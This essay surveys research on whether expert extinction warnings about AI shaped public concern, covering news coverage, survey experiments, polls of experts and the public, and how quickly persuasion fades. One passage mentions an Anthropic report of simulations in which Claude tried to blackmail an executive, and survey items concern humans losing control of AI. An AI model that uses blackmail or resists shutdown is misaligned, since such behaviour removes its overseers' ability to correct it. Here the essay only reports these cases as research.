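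The harms fell into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal rights, content safety risks, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks ranked fifth even in the years of the letters.

The ranking covers almost three years together, so extinction could still have dominated for a few weeks in 2023. It also gives a line deep in an article the same weight as a front-page headline. The researchers could download only 26% of the articles they wanted, and paywalls were one of the main obstacles. Newspapers that charge readers may therefore be underrepresented, including the *New York Times*, which broke the news about Hinton. But the gap between what reporters wrote about AI in general and what they wrote about the letters is plausible, because a newspaper can run dozens of stories about deepfakes and job losses and still illustrate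 its story about extinction with a picture of the Terminator.

Coverage also varied by country and politics. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and found that news outlets in these countries ranked the risks differently. American outlets on the left and right also had different priorities and described the risks in politicised language. Readers would have seen a warning from Hinton alongside different other dangers depending on where they lived and which newspaper they read. A single warning is therefore unlikely to affect everyone in the same way, and a national poll average could hide a rise in one group and a fall in another.

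### Attention without action

Trippenbach and colleagues go further and argue that extinction warnings get attention but don't mobilise people. Most of these writers work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, and they accept that AI might cause extinction, so they have no obvious reason to dismiss the warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, and his family's lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. A small rise in searches for "AI extinction" that month seems to have come from the same story.

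They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They admit that none of these has direct experimental support in the case of AI. The first also fits poorly with polls, since nuclear war is at least as deadly as a rogue AI and tops the list of extinction fears in both Britain and the United States. They reply, in effect, that the difference is experience. The 1983 television film *The Day After* raised concern about nuclear war because many viewers could remember bombed cities, while nobody has memories of an AI takeover.

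To test the idea, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose from each set the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might call everything important. A message that was shown 3,500 times and chosen as most likely 700 times and least likely 1,050 times would score (700 − 1,050) / 3,500 = −0.1. A score of zero means that respondents chose the message as most likely and least likely equally often.

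Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

A message can rank last among six themes and still have an effect. People might be willing to sign a petition about extinction but more willing to sign one about their children. The researchers could also test only three wordings of each theme, and they recorded only what people said would make them act. Searches are an imperfect measure of mobilisation too, because someone can join a campaign or write to a politician without typing "AI regulation" into Google.

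The argument also depends on which polls one reads. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, but in YouGov's question about the end of the human race, concern fell and then partly recovered. From December 2024 to June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 47%, a much larger change than any YouGov recorded after the 2023 statement. Yet in spring 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell.

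## Experiments that change the message or the speaker

Polls from 2023 can't separate the effect of Hinton's departure from that of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else people read about that spring. An experiment can, because the researcher decides who reads what. Suppose 2,000 people sign up for a survey, and a computer randomly picks half of them to read a warning about extinction first. Both halves have lived through the same product launches, and they should be similar in the films they have seen and the anxieties they already had. Apart from the warning, they should differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as the sample grows. If the warned half is clearly more worried afterwards, the warning caused it.

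The drawback of these experiments is that they are artificial. Participants read what the researcher gives them, usually for pay, while in ordinary life most people never see any particular warning. So an experiment can show that expert warnings can change people's level of concern, the first of the four possible relations, but not that the warnings of 2014 or 2023 did.

An experiment's result also depends on what the researcher varies. In an invented example, people who read nothing rate their worry about AI at 40 out of 100. People who read a warning from an unknown engineer rate it at 46, and people who read the same words under Hinton's name rate it at 47. The message raised worry by six points, and Hinton's name raised it by one more. A researcher who compared only the first and third groups would find a seven-point difference and might credit all of it to Hinton.

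### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the 2023 letters feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice.

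Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

They then asked participants to rate catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits in three ways:

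- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant it would be if it happened.

The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi report a p-value with each estimate (the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect), and the 95% intervals are approximations calculated from these p-values. Where a p-value rounds to zero, the interval is the widest one consistent with that rounding.

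| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
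| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |

The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

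The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was proportionally smaller on the ten-point scale, where it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

Only one result supports the critics' fear that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third experiment was larger and found a slight rise, with an interval that excludes a fall of that size. The other estimates for immediate harms are all positive. Frightening stories about AI seem to make readers a bit more suspicious of AI in general.

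Across all the groups, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe for humanity should matter more than a biased hiring program. Some participants may have rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they doubted it would happen.

Hoes and Gilardi write of public concern, but these ratings are closer to risk perception, because a person can think AI is capable of something terrible without worrying about it. They added the other two questions because the capability question mixes up how likely a harm is with how serious it is. Yet capability is the only measure of catastrophic risk for which the article's text states an effect. The text doesn't report whether the headlines made catastrophe seem more likely within ten years, which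 is closer to what most people mean by being worried.

Some people in the control group already knew about the subject. By 2024 the letters and Hinton's departure had been in the news for months, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who may already have read dozens. The effect could be larger on someone hearing about the risk of extinction from AI for the first time.

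Even a secure result about readers would not settle the critics' complaint, because much of it concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can draw attention away from documented harms. According to the review, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers and foundations have limited time and money, and could neglect discrimination even if every voter still cared about it.

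The researchers varied the message but not the speaker. Every headline had the same newspaper style, and no group read the same warning from a different person. The survey experiment in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* also varied only the message in this sense. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, including a control group, to compare articles that predicted doom with more hopeful ones. This design can show whether a grim tone frightens people more, but with about 300 people in each group, it could easily miss small differences.

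### A packet that included Hinton

One experiment did use a real expert's warning. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it as thinking, wanting or deciding. They gave Americans with no background in computer science seven or eight pages of articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without such language, and asked for their views on AI before and after. They kept the 718 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. The wording made little difference. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

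To check that a reading session could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet containing excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, the *New York Times* story on Hinton's departure, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably. The researchers calculated that their data were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. The readers also became less confident that testing could make AI safe.

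The first result is convincing because people answered the same question before and after. The second is weaker because the researchers asked different questions about testing each time. For example, they first asked whether testing could eliminate flaws, and afterwards whether it could prevent people from using AI for harmful purposes. Some of the lost confidence may be due to the second question being about a harder task.

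The answers about losing control of AI show that a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Among Doomsday readers, average agreement that humans could lose control fell by 0.14 points, but the statements rated afterwards were more extreme, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. In the four groups that read neutral articles, agreement fell further, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points. Compared with those groups, the Doomsday readers were more inclined to believe that humans could lose control.

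The experiment can't isolate Hinton's effect. He was one of three sources in the packet, and no group read the packet without him or read his warnings under another name. The neutral articles about chatbots and recommendation systems don't offer a comparison with another real expert, because the researchers replaced real people's names with invented ones.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, one of the best-known advocates of the extinction argument, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event seems like a good test of the effect a speaker can have. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

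*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* analyses the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event. Roughly 180 people attended, of whom 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from wide bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people near the middle changing their answer can move the median a whole band. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

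Most of the movement came from people who knew little or a moderate amount about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about it before. The figure for experts is two people out of ten, and they might have moved for any reason.

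It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because they had not already heard the argument and formed a view of it. But the familiarity question came only after the event, which could explain part of the pattern. Someone whose view had just changed might have felt that they hadn't known much before, and someone unmoved might have felt that they had heard it all.

There was no control group. People might have given higher estimates after an hour in a hall with others interested in extinction, whatever Soares had said, and some may have felt obliged to the speaker to give a higher number. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. The audience was also unusual from the start. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards.

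The two researchers were the speaker and the moderator. They acknowledge most of these problems and say that the results may not apply to other speakers or audiences. Estimates rose in a willing audience after an hour of argument, but we can't tell how much of the rise was due to Soares, his argument or the setting.

### The same warning from different people

To find a speaker effect, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change the name. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, changed both. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling AI, Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that doesn't mention existential risk. If Russell's readers became more worried than Joy's,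 the reason could be Russell's reputation, his argument or his prose.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, avoided this problem by varying the message and the speaker independently. Each of 2,142 American adults was in a control group or read one of four short texts. Two texts described the environmental benefits of AI and two described its energy use. In each pair, one text was attributed to a scientist and the other to a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average rating was 8.5.

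| Text and messenger | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Benefits, from a scientist | +20.4 |
| Benefits, from a news outlet | +20.7 |
| Energy use, from a scientist | −28.4 |
| Energy use, from a news outlet | −30.4 |

The message had a large effect, but it hardly mattered who delivered it. The speaker affected only one of about 14 outcomes, with participants preferring AI-enabled fridges slightly more when a scientist described the benefits. With that many outcomes, at least one such difference would appear by chance about half the time. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier home heating experiment by Hafner and colleagues in which the messenger did not matter either.

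The text about energy use also lowered participants' expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, so a warning can worsen people's view of AI as a whole without mentioning extinction.

This is the best evidence here that the speaker's identity adds little, but it has two limitations besides its subject. First, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so the experiment compared hearing from a scientist directly with hearing from one through a reporter. Comparing a scientist with a celebrity or an anonymous user might have given a different result. Second, none of the speakers was famous, so the experiment couldn't show whether a name like Hawking's would lead more people to read about AI and electricity.

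### Credible critics and emotional language

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, used speakers closer to the ones people meet online. In May 2024 they showed 102 university students in China invented posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to X. ChatGPT had written the posts, all of them negative about AI, and 30 people had rated how emotionally intense each one was.

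The researchers created speaker profiles that imitated real Weibo accounts with more than 300,000 followers and asked people to rate the speakers' expertise. They kept the six profiles rated highest and the six rated lowest. Each profile had one intense post and one calmer one, which gave 24 posts in four combinations of high or low credibility and high or low intensity. Every student saw all 24 posts. After each one, they rated on seven-point scales how useful AI is and how easy it is to use, and answered four questions about AI anxiety, such as whether AI could pose substantial risks to society.

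The students rated AI as *more* useful after reading criticism from the credible speakers (4.77) than from the others (4.58), the opposite of what one would expect. They also rated it as slightly easier to use (3.91 against 3.83), and this difference was significant in one of the researchers' tests but not in another. Usefulness ratings averaged higher after intense posts (4.83) than after calmer ones (4.52).

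Liu and colleagues suggest that the students distrusted experts and reacted against them, which they connect with anti-intellectualism. A simpler explanation is possible, because some of their credible speakers were executives at AI companies or people who regularly recommended AI products. When such people complain about AI, readers may infer that it is powerful enough to be worth complaining about. A post saying that AI will put everyone out of work is negative, but it also implies that AI can do the work.

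The anxiety results are more relevant to public concern. Intense posts made students more anxious than calm posts did, by 0.71 points when the speaker had low credibility and by 1.05 points when the speaker had high credibility. The gap was larger for credible speakers because their calm posts left students less anxious than calm posts from less credible speakers did. After intense posts, students were about equally anxious regardless of the speaker's credibility.

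Anxiety also partly offset the increase in usefulness ratings. Intense posts raised anxiety, and more anxious students rated AI as less useful and harder to use. But intense posts also raised usefulness ratings in some other way, and that effect was stronger, so the ratings still rose overall. Statisticians call this suppression because the effect through anxiety hides part of the other effect.

The sample is too small to support much of this. Showing each student every post helps, because each student serves as their own comparison, but the main tests seem to include only about 80 of the 102 students. The anxiety analysis apparently treated some 2,400 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There were only six speakers of each kind, so one or two unusual profiles could account for a gap of 0.19 points. After reading 24 complaints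 about AI, many students probably guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The experiment also had no group that read praise or nothing at all, so it can compare one critic with another but can't show whether the criticism made the students like AI more or less than before. University students, half of them studying for a master's degree, may be more used to judging experts than most people are.

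In a national survey of American adults by Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, respondents rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mostly because of one aspect of prudence. The ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. This low opinion of AI scientists could weaken their warnings, but it could also strengthen them, since a warning from people whose caution the public already doubts may sound like an admission.

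Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, ran a more direct test in China in April 2026. The experiment showed 635 adults an invented Weibo post about a risk from AI, attributed to a scientist, a government, an AI company, the traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI system. Half read about a visible risk and half about an invisible one. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds before answering questions, including one on fear of AI, which is something close to concern. Zhang has published the raw data. But only about 106 people saw the post from each source. If answers typically differ from the average by 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of more than about half a point between sources. That is several times the gap in usefulness that Liu and colleagues found between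 their speakers.

### How long a change lasts

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes after people read the text. A warning matters more if the worry it causes lasts, and there is reason to expect much of that worry to fade. In experiments by King, Schneer and White, newspaper articles stopped affecting discussion on Twitter within a week, though those experiments measured attention rather than concern.

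*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults discussed political issues for about nine minutes with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so a headline would presumably have a smaller lasting effect.

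*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports much faster fading. Chatbots moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points immediately and 1.9 at follow-up, about a seventh of the initial effect. Skilled human persuaders moved it by 7.3 points at first and 0.4 later, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants argued directly with a chatbot or a person, which is a stronger treatment than reading a quotation from Hinton.

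Neither experiment was about extinction, and fear may not fade the way political opinions do. But if the effect of the extinction headlines followed the slower pattern, it would fall from 0.28 points to about 0.1 after a month, or to 0.04 with the faster one. Fading would also help to explain why polls barely moved in 2023 even though warnings work in experiments. But people can see more than one warning. For a reader who saw coverage of Hinton in May, the extinction statement a few weeks later and the Bletchley summit in November, each might have restored the effect that had faded. No experiment here gave people a second warning.

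### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have run a large trial that keeps a warning about catastrophe fixed, varies who gives it and asks people weeks later how worried they are. One difficulty is that researchers shouldn't attribute invented words to real scientists. The 2023 extinction statement avoids this problem because hundreds of people signed the same sentence. Researchers could show different groups the statement, truthfully attributed to Hinton, the head of an AI company or a little-known professor, show it to another group with no name attached, and have a control group read about something else.

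A bigger difficulty is the number of participants needed. Suppose that answers to a five-point question about worry typically differ from the average by about 1.1 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two groups, a researcher needs about 1,900 people in each group who are still answering a month later. The five groups above would need 9,500 people, not counting those who drop out. That is close to the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments. If Hinton's name added only 0.05 points to the effect of the sentence alone, detecting the difference would take about 7,600 people in each group.

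Even this trial would not measure whether fame gets more people to read a warning, because every participant has to read it. Outside an experiment, Hinton and the little-known professor would not have the same audience. One solution would be to show some participants a page of headlines and let them choose what to open. If more of them clicked on Hinton, and were still more worried a month later than people whose page didn't include him, the trial would have measured his effect on both attention and concern.

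## Surveys of AI experts, the public and news audiences

Nobody has run a trial to isolate Hinton's influence on public worry about AI, but surveys allow a cruder check. If the public had learned its worry from experts as a group, we would expect experts to be at least as worried. Several research teams have asked both groups similar questions, and the experts are usually less worried.

### Experts and the public compared

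Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) is based on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the summer and autumn of 2024. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences.

| Answer | AI experts | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
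| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| ... about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| ... about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| ... about bias | 55% | 55% |

Gender explains little of the gap in concern between the experts and the public, although most of the experts were men and men were less concerned than women. Among women, 24% of experts and 55% of the public were more concerned than excited, and among men the figures were 11% and 46%. Of the experts, 76% also thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally.

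The public's concern had risen before this survey. About four in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2022, and roughly half were in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and the open letters. Pew Research Center surveyed experts only once, so its figures can't show whether their concern rose too.

The specific worries in this comparison did not include extinction, which Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked about in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 according to the abstract) and 119 academic experts about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the public saw more risk than the experts (34.7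 against 19.3) and less benefit (−5.2 against 15.3). The table shows how likely each group thought some of the statements were.

| In ten years, AI ... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| considers humans as a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 |
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 |
| supervises our private life | +61.1 | +55.6 |
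| divides society | +43.8 | +42.4 |

The two groups disagreed most about machines escaping control or turning on people, and hardly at all about surveillance or social division. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little, but a 56-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

Careless answers may account for some of the gap. The public rated the value of AI destroying humanity at only −43.4, which is mild for such a bad outcome, while the experts rated it −80.8. Suppose that attentive members of the public agreed with the experts about its value, and that everyone else clicked at random and averaged zero. By this crude correction, just over half of the public were paying attention, and they would have rated its likelihood at about −37, still far above the experts' −76. Brauner and colleagues had also removed people who failed an attention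 check or rushed through the survey.

The expert sample also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited it through their own networks and published email addresses, about two-thirds of the experts lived in Germany, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman for the idea that experts influence how the public sees AI risk. But if the public had learned from experts like these, it would think extinction much less likely than it does.

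### How many researchers fear extinction

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 responses analysed from June and July 2024. Of these researchers, 9% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Researchers and the public had the same top three when choosing possible harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

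The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading and sorting these answers by hand and adds that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Existential risk and the four categories closest to it (alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment) add up to 12%. The share of answers in at least one of these five categories is probably lower, because an answer could be placed in up to three. Still, fear of advanced AI in this broad sense may be about as common as fear of malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6%.

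A survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on existential risk, gives a very different impression. In 2023 it asked 2,778 AI researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

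Both results could be true of the same people. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name misuse as the main worry because it is already happening. University College London recorded only the worry that came first, while AI Impacts asked for a number even from people who had hardly thought about the subject. People like round numbers, and 5% or 10% is easier to write down than 0.3%. The median answer also varied with small changes in wording, from 5% for one version of the question to 10% for another that mentioned humans being unable to control AI.

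O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that its question hides their diversity and uncertainty. This is a good reason not to take the percentages literally. But asking researchers for one worry also has a drawback, because the answers don't distinguish those who dismiss extinction from those who rank it a close second.

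The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts contacted people who had published in major conferences and journals. The London team emailed nearly 100,000 researchers with papers on a preprint website, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The response rate was 7.6%. People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, and with a low response rate this could skew the results considerably.

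The smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows how much results depend on the wording of the question, even among the same people. Of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements. A headline could accurately have reported either that most of the experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe or that nearly half think the risk is overstated.

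In the same survey, respondents rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a five-point scale. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and many of them came from an AI safety fellowship programme.

### Which experts could have moved the public

The typical AI researcher is less worried than the public in these surveys, so the version of Neri and Cozman's claim in which the public simply copied its level of worry from researchers is unlikely. If experts did raise public concern, they were probably the few whom the news features. In the London survey, 3.4% of researchers feared extinction above all. A television debate between one of them and a colleague who disagrees gives half its airtime to that small minority.

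However, a calm expert could still spread worry, because a 5% chance of catastrophe may frighten a viewer even if it doesn't trouble the researcher who gave the estimate. The German ratings suggest that such different reactions only partly explain the public's greater worry, since the public thought extinction both more likely and more frightening than the experts did.

The gap may also be older than the famous warnings, which might then have widened it, narrowed it or left it unchanged. A single comparison in 2024 can't show which, or how AI researchers feel now, after two years of rapid progress and several serious incidents.

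### Worries about jobs, privacy and false information

A more basic objection is that most public worry about AI has little to do with extinction. Inaccurate information, lost human connection and lost jobs each greatly concern more than half of American adults. On this view, warnings about extinction would explain only a small part of the concern that polls record, so it hardly matters who gave them.

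Unprompted answers support the objection. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Nearly half gave general answers such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13% described AI as a Pandora's box, a technology that lets loose dangers nobody can control. Only 56 people, about 3% of the sample, mentioned the end of the world or machines taking over, while 39 mentioned surveillance and 38 mentioned job losses. The survey took place more than five years after Hawking's BBC interview. A further 11% mentioned science fiction, including 35 people who named the *Terminator* films, so a few more people probably had killer machines in mind.

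Experts could still have influenced the public despite this objection, since they warn about everyday harms too. They were almost exactly as concerned as the public about bias and inaccurate information. That similarity is equally consistent with the public having learned these worries from experts and with everyone having seen the same fake pictures and wrong answers.

The public's fear of unemployment does not seem to have come from experts. The American experts were much less concerned about job losses than the public, and the German study suggests that this is because experts see job losses as less bad rather than less likely. Its experts thought it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but they rated that outcome as roughly neutral (+2.9), while the public rated it as bad (−33.5). The experts may have been thinking of the gains from automation, or feeling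 secure in their own careers.

In YouGov's polls, at least a third of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, and presumably many of them also feared for their jobs. The objection therefore limits the claim about experts to one kind of fear but does not refute it.

### News, science fiction and trust

Expert warnings mostly reach people through the news, so researchers have looked for links between people's news habits and their views of AI. Brewer and colleagues asked their respondents how often they followed technology news, watched science fiction and talked about new technology, and interviewed 1,205 of them again about six months later.

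In the first interview, people who followed technology news more often were more likely to describe AI as a source of progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Each step up a four-step scale of news use was associated with 34% higher odds of a Pandora's box answer, which would increase a 13% chance to about 17%.

Among people who started with the same views of AI, support had risen about 0.3 points more on a five-point scale by the second interview for those who followed technology news nearly every day than for those who rarely did. Brewer and colleagues link this to the coverage, which presented AI as progress in 55% of stories and as a danger in 33%. Watching science fiction did not predict a change by itself. But after the researchers controlled for how much news people followed, those who often watched science fiction and often talked about technology tended to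 turn against AI.

Interviewing the same people twice is better than interviewing them once because researchers can compare people who started with the same opinion, but it still doesn't show that the news changed anyone's mind. Someone who works in software may follow technology news and also grow fonder of AI for reasons unrelated to the news. The researchers accounted for education, income and several other differences, but not for occupation. They report news habits only from the first interview, so they could not check whether people who already liked AI began to read more about it. They also did not ask whether the stories quoted experts.

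Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger survey, in which Pew asked 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020 whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society. Of those who chose one of the two, 65% said good, and the share ranged from 43.4% in France to 84.5% in India.

Rice and Wu then looked at how often people came across science news and how much they trusted national institutions to do what is right. They measured trust as the average of people's trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. Each additional point of trust on a four-point scale was associated with 1.66 times the odds of calling AI good, and each additional step in science news exposure with 1.09 times the odds. If 65% of a group called AI good, one more point of trust would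 correspond to about 76%, and one more step of news exposure to about 67%. Trust was more strongly linked to views of AI than news exposure was, though both links were small next to everything else that shapes opinion.

These interviews happened only once, so they don't show which attitude influences the other. People may like AI because they trust those who promote it, or trust business leaders more because they like what business has built. Having a good job and a competent government could also produce both attitudes. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. If trusted people were mostly praising AI in 2020, those who trusted them more would also approve of AI more, but the same trust could spread alarm once the people they trusted began to sound worried.

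The results by country only partly fit Neri's contrast between Western fear of robots and Japanese affection for them. About 78% of Japanese respondents called AI good, compared with 56% of Americans and 54% of Britons. But 73.5% of respondents in both Spain and Sweden also called it good, and only 54% of Malaysians did, so the results don't divide simply between East and West.

### Agreement with a named expert

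When a poll names an expert, the percentage who agree doesn't show how many did so because the expert said it. In a King's College London poll of May 2026, nearly six in ten people agreed with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. As with the extinction sentence in 2023, some of them may have already believed it or found it plausible on first reading.

In 2024, months before Amodei made the forecast, 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs, according to Pew Research Center. People can be concerned about job losses without accepting a specific forecast, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a majority might have agreed with him anyway.

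Pollsters could measure the effect of the name by giving half the respondents the same forecast without it. The name might lower agreement, since some people may suspect the head of an AI company of advertising his product. YouGov found a four-point difference when it mentioned technology leaders in 2023. To detect a difference of that size reliably, pollsters would need about 2,400 people in each half, more than most polls interview in total.

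Even this comparison would measure only how including Amodei's name affects people's answers during the poll. It would miss any influence he had before then, because people who had already picked up the forecast from the news would tend to agree with both versions.

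## Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026

Unlike Amodei, who was already well known when he forecast the loss of office jobs, Jacob Coxon was not well known when his warning spread across X in September 2026. He was a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge quantities of text. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes him as having almost no online footprint and being a minor figure even among San Francisco's AI safety advocates.

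### From a thread to the Senate

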